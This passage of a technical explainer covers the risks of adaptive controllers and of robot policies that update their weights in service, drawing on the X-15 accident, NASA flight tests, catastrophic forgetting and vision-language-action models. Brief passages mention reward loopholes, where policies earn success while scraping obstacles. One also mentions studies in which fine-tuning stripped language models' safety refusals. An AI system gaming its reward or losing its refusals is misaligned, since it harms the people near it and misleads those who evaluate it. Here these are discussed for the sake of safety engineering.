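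Drift can also come and go, a pattern called bursting. While an arm repeats one gentle movement for hours, noise slowly moves its gains in a direction that the tracking error does not reveal. Eventually a gain crosses the limit of stability and the arm begins to shake. This motion is varied enough for the adaptation law to bring the gain back, so the arm settles and the drift starts again. Anyone who checked the robot between bursts would find it tracking well. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (2025) cites an analysis of bursting in systems that already had leakage, one of the standard remedies for drift.

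### The Rohrs counterexample

In 1982 Rohrs and colleagues showed that controllers with a stability proof could fail on machines only slightly different from the ones in the proof. In their best-known example, the designer models the machine as 2/(s + 1), where s stands for differentiation. Any positive feedback gain k would keep such a machine stable, and k = 1 would give the response the designer wants. The real machine also has a fast part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which is similar to what a flexible gearbox might add and has effects that fade within about a fifth of a second.

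The full loop has the characteristic equation

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0,

which is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k. That puts the limit at k ≈ 17. At k = 1 the fast part hardly matters, and a fixed controller would work well. However, nothing in the adaptive law stops k from rising past 17. A constant disturbance in the measured output can push it there, for the same reason that the parked arm's torque drifts. So can a command that oscillates at about 16 radians per second, the frequency at which the machine moves in the opposite direction to its input. Past the limit the loop oscillates, the errors grow, and the law raises k further.

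Adapting faster makes such oscillation more likely. If the shoulder joint moves at about 1 radian per second, small errors in speed and gain have the characteristic equation s² + 4s + γ = 0. They die away smoothly when γ = 4, but when γ = 400 they oscillate at about 20 radians per second with very little damping. That frequency is well inside the range where the neglected part of Rohrs's machine matters. Nguyen warns in *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain* that fast adaptation can be a problem on a damaged aircraft, where the controller may have to adapt quickly to reduce its tracking error.

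### What the remedies give up

Leakage pulls the parameter back towards zero by adding the term −σθ to the adaptation law, which becomes θ̇ = γe − σθ. With σ = 0.1 per second, the parked arm's torque settles where 0.01 = 0.1θ, at 0.1 N·m. Projection stops the update at a fixed bound but still lets the parameter move back inside. With a bound of ±0.05 N·m, the torque reaches the bound after five seconds and stays there. A dead zone switches learning off while the error is small, and a lower adaptation rate makes the parameter change more slowly.

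An uncompensated 3 kg box makes the shoulder sag by 4.5°. The table also shows how much of that sag the controller can remove under each remedy.

| Remedy (γ = 1 unless stated) | Stored torque after an hour on the brake | Effect on the sag with a 3 kg box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36 N·m, still rising | Disappears |
| Leakage of 0.1 per second | 0.1 N·m | Falls by 3% |
| Projection to ±0.05 N·m | 0.05 N·m | Falls by 0.2% |
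| Projection to ±40 N·m | 36 N·m, still rising | Disappears |
| Dead zone of 0.02 radians | 0 | Falls to 1.1° |
| γ = 0.1 | 3.6 N·m, still rising | Disappears ten times more slowly |

With these numbers, leakage and tight projection prevent the drift, but they also prevent nearly all the useful learning. A projection bound wide enough for the robot's heaviest load, 5 kg, allows the whole hour's drift. The dead zone does best here, but only because the bias happens to be smaller than the threshold. It also leaves the hand about 1.6 cm too low.

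The adaptation rate γ involves a similar trade-off. At γ = 1, the learned torque takes five minutes to compensate for 63% of a new load, which is too slow for a payload that changes in half a second. Raising γ to 1,000 cuts that time to 0.3 seconds, if the joint's own dynamics allow it, but the parked arm's learned torque then reaches 36 N·m in 3.6 seconds.

*Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that leakage can worsen the transient response and leaves a final error whose size is unknown because it depends on the unknown parameter. Leakage also makes the estimate an unreliable measure of the physical quantity, so maintenance staff can't use it to spot wear. The paper favors combining a dead zone, an adaptation rate that falls as the gain grows, and extra damping.

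Nguyen compares two ways to make leakage more selective. One scales it with the tracking error, so that leakage stops once the machine tracks well. The other, his own, makes the damping depend on how much excitation the signals contain. In simulations of a damaged transport aircraft, it allowed fast adaptation without the high-frequency oscillation. Nguyen also notes that certifiers usually ask for stability margins, meaning how far the gain or delay could change before the loop goes unstable, but engineers have no standard tool for computing them for nonlinear adaptive controllers.

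### The X-15's gain changer

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. Its tail surfaces worked well in dense air and hardly at all above the atmosphere, so the right gain varied greatly within one flight. On two of the three aircraft, the pilot selected the gains. The third, X-15-3, had the MH-96, an adaptive system from Minneapolis-Honeywell.

The MH-96 set its gains from oscillations in its control loops, not from the error in tracking its reference models, which had time constants of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that a gain changer raised each gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep that small oscillation below a preset amplitude. The pilot got nearly the same response at any speed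 or height, and the designers did not need airspeed data or accurate aerodynamic data.

The system flew 65 times, from December 1961 until the fatal flight, and reached 108 km. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in most phases of flight but preferred it in very thin air. On re-entry, its higher gain damped out oscillations before the deceleration built up. It also kept working despite a distorted tail panel and a thick experimental coating on one side of the tail. Pilots generally did not notice when an electronic component failed in flight, partly because the gain changer compensated. NASA counted this as reliability, but the same masking of faults makes adaptive calibration hard to maintain.

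The gain was away from its intended value most of the time, and the pilot usually couldn't tell. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's stick movements reduced it. During re-entry, slack in the mechanical linkage hid the first oscillations, so the gain stayed at maximum after the air had become dense enough to require a much lower gain.

On two flights, X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable in roll. In the one NASA describes in detail, a modest pitch command arrived while the pitch gain was far too high, and the actuators reached their speed limit. The surfaces could move at only 26° per second, so they could follow a swing of ±15° no faster than about once every 3.6 seconds. When commands came faster, the surfaces lagged and the damping failed. Pitch and roll used the same surfaces, so no surface movement was left to control roll. The resulting large command also saturated the electronics,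 which kept the gain changer from detecting the fast oscillation, and the gain rose further.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, reconstruct the last flight of X-15-3 from telemetry and radio calls. A minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The pilot, Major Michael Adams, reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers. The aircraft drifted slowly in yaw while ground control told him that his heading was good. He switched to manual thrusters, probably misread an attitude instrument that had two display modes, and forgot to disengage the MH-96. He then reported a spin, and 29 seconds later the aircraft came out of it in an inverted dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went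 into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at full speed. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds later.

Researchers disagree about how much adaptation was to blame. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky trace the loss of control to the adaptive controller. They simulated the aircraft with a reconstructed MH-96 and modelled the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its path, and entered a spin and a limit cycle, much as the real one had. When they substituted a modern adaptive controller that had a Lyapunov stability proof and explicitly accounted for actuator saturation, the simulated aircraft completed the manoeuvre. They conclude that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

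That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Dydek and colleagues had no recorded flight data from the crash, chose the 80% figure themselves, and used a simple control loop in place of the pilot. Their simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams did. A later version of the work, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), says only that the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led to the instability".

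Barshi and colleagues name as causal factors the failure to test the experiment's hardware for high altitude and the failure of both the aircraft's design and ground control to warn the pilot, but not the adaptation. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain separately, as a contributing factor, along with a design that let a failure in the system interfere with the pilot's control. Even so, they conclude that the limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that disengaging the MH-96 would probably have prevented it. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise stress the combined effect of electrical, control and instrument failures on the pilot's decisions.

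The timeline favours this second account of how the emergency began, since the spin came 36 seconds before the limit cycle. A fixed gain set equally high could also produce such an oscillation, which sustains itself once the actuators reach their speed limit, as NASA observed of the earlier incidents. But the MH-96 was designed to run at the edge of stability, and it left Adams no chance to recover after he had stopped the spin. According to Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, the accident was the only loss of crew up to then on an aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

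NASA engineers explained the limit cycle with describing functions, a pencil-and-paper method that approximates a nonlinear part, such as a rate-limited actuator, by a gain and lag for each size of oscillation (NASA, 2015). Jeb Orr, who worked on the review, thought designers who relied on simulation alone might have missed this case.

### Neural-network adaptation on an F-15

Four decades later, NASA flew an adaptive controller with most of the standard remedies built in. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* describes a modified F-15 fighter with a conventional model-following controller and a small neural network that added corrections. The network was little more than a weighted sum, like the last layer of a larger network. Its seven pitch weights acted mainly as adjustments to the existing gains.

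The learning law was proportional to the error, with leakage and a dead zone. Engineers simulated moderately aggressive flying without failures and set the dead zone at 120% of the resulting errors, so that ordinary flying would cause little or no learning. They also put limits on the weights. A separate flight-critical processor held further limits and safety monitors.

To imitate damage, the engineers altered how the small forward wings, or canards, responded to the aircraft's angle of attack. The more negative the multiplier, the less stable the aircraft. They measured its margins with and without adaptation:

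| Canard multiplier | Gain margin without → with adaptation | Phase margin without → with adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 5.3 → 6.3 dB | 47° → 47° |
| −1.00 | 3.1 → 6.5 dB | 41° → 47° |
| −1.25 | 2.5 → 4.6 dB | 28° → 41° |
| −1.50 | 1.7 → 5.0 dB | 17° → 46° |

At −1.50, the fixed controller could have lost 18% of its loop gain before going unstable, while the adapted one could have lost 44%. Adaptation made little difference for the mildest failure. These figures are calculated as if the weights stayed constant at their average during each measurement, although they were changing in flight.

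The weights also kept changing when the pilot repeated a frequency sweep, a test in which he moves the stick back and forth faster and faster, and one weight reached its limit. The aircraft then followed the reference model more closely, but its loop gain had risen, which reduced the stability margin at high frequencies and produced the beginnings of a resonance at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that further increases could excite the aircraft's structure. The learning law did not measure stability margin, so it would respond only after oscillations had begun. Pilots don't fly frequency sweeps in normal service, but Bosworth thinks that gusts or an abrupt evasive manoeuvre could have a similar effect.

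A warehouse arm could get into the same state if it were given a target it couldn't reach, such as a fast trajectory with a heavy box. The error would persist no matter how well the gains suited the arm, and the adaptation law would keep raising them. Freezing the gains once tracking is good enough would prevent this, as would capping them well below the level at which the gearbox begins to resonate.

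### A gain that returns to its tested value

NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis Moon missions, uses a descendant of the MH-96 with a more modest job. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, kept a conventional controller with tested gains and multiplied its output by a single number k_T for each axis. That number has a fixed lower limit k₀, and its adaptive part k_a = k_T − k₀ follows

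k̇_a = ((k_max − k_a)/k_max) a e_r² − α k_a y_s − β(k_T − 1).

The first term raises the gain when the rocket strays from its reference model (e_r), and fades out as k_a approaches its upper limit k_max. The second lowers the gain when fast oscillation (y_s) appears in the control command. The last is leakage, but it pulls the multiplier towards 1, which restores the tested controller when nothing is wrong. This avoids much of the drawbacks of ordinary leakage, because the tested controller already provides most of the control.

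*Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) reports that the early design limited the multiplier to between 0.5 and 2, matching the usual requirement that a rocket tolerate a halving or doubling of its loop gain. In 2013 the software flew an F/A-18 fighter through 95 rocket-like trajectories, and a longer programme of analysis followed. The team learned little about the adaptation from ordinary simulations with randomly varied conditions, because the conventional controller coped and the multiplier hardly moved. They therefore tested the controller with the multiplier held at each limit, checked mathematically whether any variation between the limits could destabilise the rocket, and wrote simulations intended to make the system fail.

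On the first Artemis launch, in November 2022, the multiplier generally stayed within 10% of 1, apart from an expected larger change in yaw as the boosters burned out. It was more active in roll than the simulations had predicted, which the engineers concluded was probably due to friction in the bearings on which the engines swivel. The adaptation did no harm on this one nearly normal flight. The evidence that it helps comes from the fighter tests and from simulations, in which it added 5 dB of gain margin on average.

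The same scheme would let the warehouse robot's shoulder gain vary between 150 and 600 N·m per radian, and its makers could test the arm at both limits, empty and carrying 5 kg. At the upper limit, they would need to check contact force as well as stability. If a person blocks the arm 0.1 radians short of its target at a reach of 0.8 m, the arm presses on them with about 38 newtons at a gain of 300 and 75 newtons at a gain of 600.

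## Why is it risky to update a robot's policy weights while it works?

Updating a policy's weights in service is risky because one change affects the robot's behaviour in many situations at once, and no sensor on the robot can measure whether the new weights are right. It is practical to test a single shoulder gain at its upper and lower limits, but testing every combination of limits for the policy's 50 million weights would take 2^50,000,000 tests. Most of the evidence on what goes wrong comes from simulation, with a few experiments on real arms. Large pretrained policies sometimes keep their old skills well when they learn new ones, usually because the training included old data.

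### What one update changes

Policies usually learn by gradient descent. The software measures an error, computes how much each weight contributed to it, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a very small policy sets the warehouse robot's speed in metres per second as

v = w₁d + w₂c,

where d is the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and c is 1 when the robot carries a box. The weights are 0.4 and −0.2, so two metres from an obstacle the loaded robot drives at 0.6 m/s. The site wants 0.8 m/s there. One gradient step changes the weights to 0.48 and −0.16, which gives exactly 0.8. Half a metre from a person, however, the loaded robot used to stop, because 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.2 is zero. It now creeps forward at 0.08 m/s, although the update used no data from that situation.

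For any policy π, a small step that corrects an error δ in situation x changes the output in another situation x′ by about

Δπ(x′) ≈ η δ ∇π(x) · ∇π(x′),

where η is the step size and ∇π is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The side effect disappears only when the two gradients are perpendicular. Engineers can compute this product for situations they have recorded, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

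Training a network on one batch of data can unexpectedly change its output for states outside that batch, an effect that *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls churn. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022), Schaul, Barreto and colleagues measured churn in agents that learn Atari video games. In one agent, a single update from 32 recorded moves changed the preferred action in about 9% of states. The rate was still around 5% late in training, when scores had stopped improving. More than 50 specialists had guessed how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states, and their median guess was 1,000.

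These agents pick whichever action has the highest estimated value, so a tiny change in the estimates can switch the action when two are nearly tied. In a policy that outputs joint speeds, a tiny change would more often shift the speeds slightly. Churn also fell sharply when the learner was linear, and the small network on NASA's F-15 was roughly linear.

An update can change many of a model's individual answers while barely changing its overall score. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026), retraining a classifier of molecules on new data changed its accuracy by 1.8 percentage points but flipped its answer for 16.1% of the test molecules.

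### Why a limit on each weight does not help

Unlike a gyroscope offset, a weight has no physical meaning or plausible range, and it can't be checked independently. Many networks use units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Doubling such a unit's bias and incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the robot's behaviour exactly the same, so a weight's value can't be interpreted on its own.

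A policy's behaviour can change a lot even if each weight can move only slightly. If a unit computes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs of size 1, changing each weight by 0.001 can change the sum by 1. Only tests of the whole policy can catch such a change, and there is no time to run them if the robot updates itself every minute.

### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

The side effects of updates can accumulate until the policy loses an old skill, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the warehouse robot handles only soft bags for a month. Every update improves its grip on bags but may also change weights that it needs for boxes. Its success rate stays high while it handles only bags, so operators may not notice the loss until it has to pick up a box again.

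A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of image-sorting tasks in a row. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse.

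In another experiment, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the floor's friction changed every 2 million steps, the robot walked well until the first change and then got worse and worse. With constant friction, its performance rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, which would take 23 days of continuous work at ten steps a second, it failed every episode. Most of the network's units had gone dormant, and its weights had kept growing.

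Dohare and colleagues largely prevented the collapse by resetting a few of the least-used units to random values during training and slightly penalizing large weights. On a working robot, this could reset units that matter only in emergencies, because the algorithm rates each unit by a running average of its contribution, and a rarely needed unit may look unused.

Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found far less plasticity loss when image and text tasks changed gradually. Tyres wear gradually, but fitting a new gripper or knocking a camera causes a sudden change. The finding also doesn't account for the constant-friction result, where the floor never changed and only the robot's own behaviour altered its data. In simulated control tasks, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement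 Learning*, found that sensor noise can speed up plasticity loss in harder tasks and slow it in easier ones.

The best case for learning in service comes from Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*. They pretrained a simulated four-legged robot and then updated its weights after every step, using only the latest experience. Some versions learned to cope with a stuck leg, a slippery floor or a shifted goal, raising success by up to 90% over the pretrained policy. Such learning could help a robot far from any repair shop. But on robot-arm tasks, performance declined over time, and recovery was limited in the more complex settings.

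One large error signal can wreck a policy that learns this way, so the more stable versions capped the size of each update. Vitchutripop and colleagues did not study forgetting. They also compared methods with batch learning by each method's highest success rate, but a robot in service has to act on its current weights, which may not be its best.

### Learning from the robot's own data

A robot records only the results of its own actions, so a mistake can reinforce itself. Suppose an update makes the warehouse robot slightly less likely to enter a narrow aisle. It then records fewer successful passes and has less data to correct the mistake. Emergencies are also rare in the data, because they rarely happen. If the robot moves 1,000 boxes a day and has one near-collision a fortnight, its data contain 14,000 ordinary episodes for each dangerous one. Any update on ordinary episodes can weaken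 the robot's emergency response, and almost no updates will include the data needed to restore it.

Training a policy on data from its own actions can also keep it stable. Schaul and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a copy of a good game-playing policy was trained only on data from the original. The copy became unstable and sometimes collapsed, partly because its training data never included the results of its own mistakes.

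*Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026) also argues that when a policy learns from rewards for its own actions, its behaviour changes gradually, because an update can only raise or lower the probability of actions it already tries. Training on human demonstrations instead pushes the policy towards the demonstrated action, however unlikely that action was before. Learning from its own actions therefore limits sudden jumps in the robot's behaviour, but many small changes can still add up, and the robot still learns nothing about aisles it avoids.

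### Exploration and incomplete rewards

Reinforcement learning requires exploration, which can push a robot over a speed limit that its policy would otherwise stay under. Suppose the policy sets a speed of 0.8 m/s near people and explores by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. About 2.3% of its commands then exceed the 1.0 m/s limit, which at ten commands a second is one every four or five seconds. The safety monitor can override these commands, but the software must then record the speed the robot actually drove, or the policy will be updated as if the robot had driven at the commanded speed.

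*ShieldVLA* (2026) trains a safety critic, a network that estimates how likely the current behaviour is to lead to harm, and reduces the total safety cost by an average of 57% over five benchmarks. But the critic needs enough experience near the boundary between safe and unsafe, which is hard to get where unsafe events are very rare, as in a well-run warehouse.

A robot's reward may also leave out damage. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six published navigation policies through simulated buildings. Between 38.5% and 56.8% of the successful runs included contact with an obstacle. The usual simulator setting lets a robot slide along a wall after touching it. When contact blocked movement instead, success rates fell by 11.7 to 36.1 percentage points. The policies stayed frozen, so the experiment doesn't show how learning would change them. But if a reward counted only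 arrivals, a run that scraped along the shelves would still count as a success, and updates would make scraping more likely. The policies' own scores also predicted collisions less well than depth measurements and recent movement did, so a robot can't rely on its policy's confidence to predict the collisions its reward leaves out.

### Faulty inputs that outlast the fault

If dirt gets on the camera lens, a frozen policy may act badly until somebody cleans the lens, but a policy that is still learning may adapt to the dirty image and then act badly after the cleaning. The damage is worse if the fault affects the reward. For example, if a gripper sensor reports a box when the gripper is empty, the robot would receive rewards for failed grasps all day. Someone who can influence what the robot sees could cause similar damage on purpose.

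Most evidence on how far the effects of bad training data can spread comes from language models. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) cites work in which harmful examples from one narrow subject made models behave badly in many others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes an experiment in which even ordinary, harmless instructions sharply reduced two models' refusals of harmful requests within five gradient steps of training. A robot's braking behaviour may be more robust than a chatbot's refusals, but these results give no reason to assume so.

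### Adapting a real arm with a safety critic

Josifovski and colleagues tried to control both unsafe exploration and forgetting in their 2025 experiments. They trained a policy in simulation, with randomly varied joint behaviour and sensor noise, then continued training it on a real KUKA arm.

The researchers' safety critic predicts the future cost of violations, separately from the reward. The training rule compares this cost with a limit b, using a slack h. When the cost is above b + h, updates aim only to reduce it, and when it is below b − h, they aim only to increase reward. Between these thresholds, updates combine both aims. If improving one would worsen the other, the software first removes the conflicting part of each gradient. On the real arm, the researchers reduced the safety limit to a tenth of its value in simulation.

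To prevent forgetting, they added a penalty called elastic weight consolidation:

L = L_task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(ρᵢ − ρ̃ᵢ)².

Here ρᵢ is a weight, ρ̃ᵢ is its value after simulation, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the policy's choice of actions in simulation depended on that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss if Fᵢ is 10, but only 0.0005 if Fᵢ is 0.1. The policy can therefore still change, mainly through weights that mattered little in simulation.

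In the first task, the policy controlled two of the arm's joints and had to reach a target and stay there. It adapted to four targets in turn, with 100 attempts of up to ten seconds for each. The reward at every step was the negative of the distance to the target. If a joint reached its safety limit, the attempt ended and the reward became zero.

This reward has a loophole because running into the limit ends the episode. An arm stuck 0.3 m from its target with 50 steps left receives a further reward of −15 if it stays there, but 0 if it hits the limit. The separate penalty for hitting the limit equals the distance times the remaining steps, which is also 15, so the arm gains nothing by ending the episode early.

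When Josifovski and colleagues trained for reward alone, the arm learned to speed up, overshot the target and hit its joint limits, and further training did not fix this. The loophole may have contributed. With the safety critic, the average cost stayed within the limit used in simulation and fell to the stricter one. The arm achieved some of this safety by performing the task less well, slowing down near targets or avoiding one close to a joint limit.

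Without the forgetting penalty, the policy adapted faster but did noticeably worse on the targets it was not practising. With the penalty, the difference was slight. Only the version with both the critic and the penalty beat the original policy over all four targets together. These results are presented as graphs, with no number given for forgetting.

In the second task, the arm had to grasp a 5 cm box without hitting its stand. After 100 practice attempts on the real arm, the results were:

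| Measure on the real arm | Policy from simulation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward per step | 0.126 ± 0.055 | 0.154 ± 0.022 |
| Average safety cost (0 is best) | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Successful grasps | 20% | 60% |

The success rates are averages over only five training runs, and the reward ranges overlap. This test also had no versions without the critic or the penalty, so it can't show which of them helped. More importantly for a robot near people, the training rule limits only the average cost, so a policy can satisfy it and still collide occasionally. The method also relies on the real arm staying within the conditions varied in simulation, and it cannot detect when the arm leaves them.

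### Do large pretrained policies forget?

The networks in the reaching task had two layers of 64 units. Newer robots often use vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to actions and can have billions of weights. Researchers disagree about how badly these models forget, but differences in training methods explain much of the disagreement.

Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, taught the model π0.5 tasks on real arms, such as stacking bowls, hanging a cup and folding a towel. After it had learned five single-arm tasks one after another, its average score was 31.4 out of 100, and its score for hanging the cup had dropped to zero. Separate models trained on one task each averaged 86.9. When training also included some demonstrations from earlier tasks, a method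 called experience replay, the final average was 97.2.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) seems to contradict this, but its main results also rely on experience replay. In simulation, the models π0 and GR00T forgot almost nothing when replaying 20% of the old data. With 2%, they lost roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, while smaller models without pretraining lost 40 to 50. Without old data, π0 and GR00T lost 70 and 75 points on one set of tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, which had worked on the two-joint task, barely helped. π0 still lost 61 points, and GR00T did no better than without it.

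The real exception comes from Hu and colleagues, whose model learned simulated tasks in sequence without data from earlier tasks and forgot almost nothing. They used reinforcement learning and trained only a small set of added weights. The forgetting returned when they used demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning, and also when they trained all the weights.

| Model and tasks | Training | Old data | Points lost on earlier tasks |
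|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, five tasks on a real arm | Demonstrations, all weights | None | 81 |
| π0.5, the same tasks | Demonstrations, all weights | At most about 100 demonstrations in total | 1.5 gained |
| π0, simulated object tasks | Demonstrations | None | 70 |
| π0, the same tasks | Demonstrations | 20% of each task | 0.7 gained |
| OpenVLA-OFT, simulated spatial tasks | Trial and reward, small added set | None | 0.3 |
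| OpenVLA-OFT, the same tasks | Demonstrations, small added set | None | 79 |

The studies use different measures. Zhu and colleagues give partial credit for unfinished tasks and compare scores after the last task, while the two simulation studies count only successes and average the losses over the whole sequence.

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulations understate forgetting because simulated tasks resemble one another, the models may have seen them in pretraining, and researchers often scale actions using data from all tasks, including those the model has not yet learned. These criticisms are reasonable, but when models learned from demonstrations without old data, they forgot about as much in simulation as on real arms. The difference in headline results therefore comes mainly from replay and the training method.

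Replaying even one stored demonstration per earlier task helped π0.5, which lost about 9 points on the real arm instead of 81. The benefit also depends on how often training uses the old data. At 5% of training steps, π0.5 lost 21 points even with the larger store. When single-arm and two-arm tasks alternated, the usual amount of replay was not enough, because training on one arm suppressed the idle arm's actions. Zhu and colleagues had to replay more old data, especially from two-arm tasks. They also got the best results by freezing the action scaling after the first task.

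Other replay methods have done worse. In *Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026), one method lost an average of 21.2 points over a series of simulated tasks, and 46 points on the worst one. *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* (2026) tested a model that generates its own replay images. On a real arm, replaying these images reduced the forgetting score from 96.3 to 60.5, which is still severe.

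A policy can quickly relearn a skill it has forgotten. In simulation, π0 needed only 6 to 11% of the original training steps to regain one. This saves time when engineers retrain a policy away from the robot, but a robot in service would have to fail at the old task before anyone noticed that the skill was lost.

None of this supports unrestricted updates on a working robot. Zhu and colleagues trained their model on eight data-centre processors, using demonstrations that people had recorded, and tested it between tasks. Hu and colleagues' method needs no old data, but it used about 50,000 practice episodes. If each episode took 20 seconds, one real arm would need almost 12 days of non-stop trial and error.

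### What a good success rate leaves out

An update can make a policy more dangerous without lowering its success rate. Zhu and colleagues deduct only half a point out of four when a robot knocks over the target bowl but completes the stack, so it still scores 87.5%. A small drop in the average score could mean either slightly clumsier folding or more frequent collisions.

Most success tests also use an empty workspace. When *VLA-Stem* (2026) added fixed and moving obstacles to simulated tasks, the standard π0.5 policy collided often.

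Results from small tests vary even without an update. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same trained policies twice on a low-cost arm. The number of successes out of ten differed by two on average between the two tests, and the outcome changed for 40 of 120 object placements.

Showing that dangerous failures are rare requires far larger tests. If a policy completes n independent trials without a dangerous failure, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. For ten clean trials, the exact formula gives a limit of 26%. To show that the warehouse robot fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 boxes, its makers would need about 30,000 clean trials, or a month of work at 1,000 boxes a day. Every change to the weights creates a new policy and restarts the count, so a robot that updated itself weekly would never finish the test.

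## Can a robot adapt without learning anything new in service?

A robot can change its behaviour a great deal without changing any stored weights. Its makers train the policy for a range of conditions, such as loads from 0 to 6 kg, and give it an extra input that describes the current condition. In service, the robot infers or measures that input, and the frozen policy responds to it. Because the policy stays the same, the makers can finish a long safety test on it, though the test covers only the conditions they thought to include.

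Suppose a push of 40 N accelerates the empty 50 kg warehouse robot at 0.8 m/s². Later, the same push gives only 0.5 m/s², so the total mass must be 80 kg and the load 30 kg. A fixed rule that subtracts 0.01 m/s from the speed for every kilogram of load then slows the robot from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s. The robot discards the load estimate after the run.

The inference can still be wrong, because a soft floor mat that drags on the wheels with 15 N would also reduce the acceleration to 0.5 m/s². With a braking force of 40 N, the loaded robot needs 1.0 m to stop from 1.0 m/s, while the empty robot on the mat needs 0.45 m. If the software infers a mat when the robot is carrying a load, the robot brakes too late.

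### Rapid Motor Adaptation

Many later systems build on Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), a four-step method that Kumar, Fu and colleagues presented in *RMA* (2021) and tested on a 12 kg four-legged robot.

1. In simulation, an encoder network receives 17 numbers that a real robot could not know directly, including the payload, the strength of each motor and the friction of the ground. It compresses them into a code of eight numbers.
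2. The policy receives this code along with the joint readings and its previous command. Reinforcement learning trains the policy and the encoder together.
3. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate the code from the last half second of readings and commands. During this training, the simulated robot walks using the module's own estimates, so the data include the stumbles that bad estimates cause.
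4. The real robot carries only the policy and the adaptation module, both frozen. The module updates the code ten times a second, and the policy issues commands a hundred times a second.

In simulated tests that went slightly beyond the training ranges, RMA succeeded in 73.5% of runs. A single policy trained to handle every condition, without input identifying the current one, succeeded in 62.4%. With the true code, which only a simulator can supply, RMA succeeded in 76.2%, so using the module's estimates instead lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points.

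The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%. It also usually carried 12 kg, twice the largest load in training, although the indoor comparisons had only five trials each. It sometimes fell after a sudden drop on stairs or when rocks blocked several of its legs.

The code has no units. Kumar and colleagues explain that it does not have to match the true conditions as long as it leads to the right action. On the oil, two of its eight numbers shifted and stayed that way while the ground was slippery. A technician could tell from them that something had changed but could not identify what it was.

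### Longer memories

A robot can detect a slip from half a second of history, but it needs more to adapt to walking without shins. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained one policy on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with legs or wheels. They gave it a memory of up to 18 seconds, which carries over from a fall to the next attempt. On simulated versions of ten existing robots it had not been trained on, the policy covered 96% of the distance to a goal on average, and 98% after five seconds of practice. Policies trained for each robot covered 99%. A version that was given the robot's geometry but had a memory of only 64 time steps covered 78%.

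When Liu and colleagues locked a real robot's knee, it tipped forwards, then walked on three legs after two or three seconds. After they removed its lower legs, it stepped on the spot for seven or eight seconds before it found a way to walk. A two-legged robot without ankle motors failed on its first attempt and walked steadily on the third. They give no success rates for these hardware trials. Failing before adapting would be unsafe for a warehouse arm holding a box above someone's hands.

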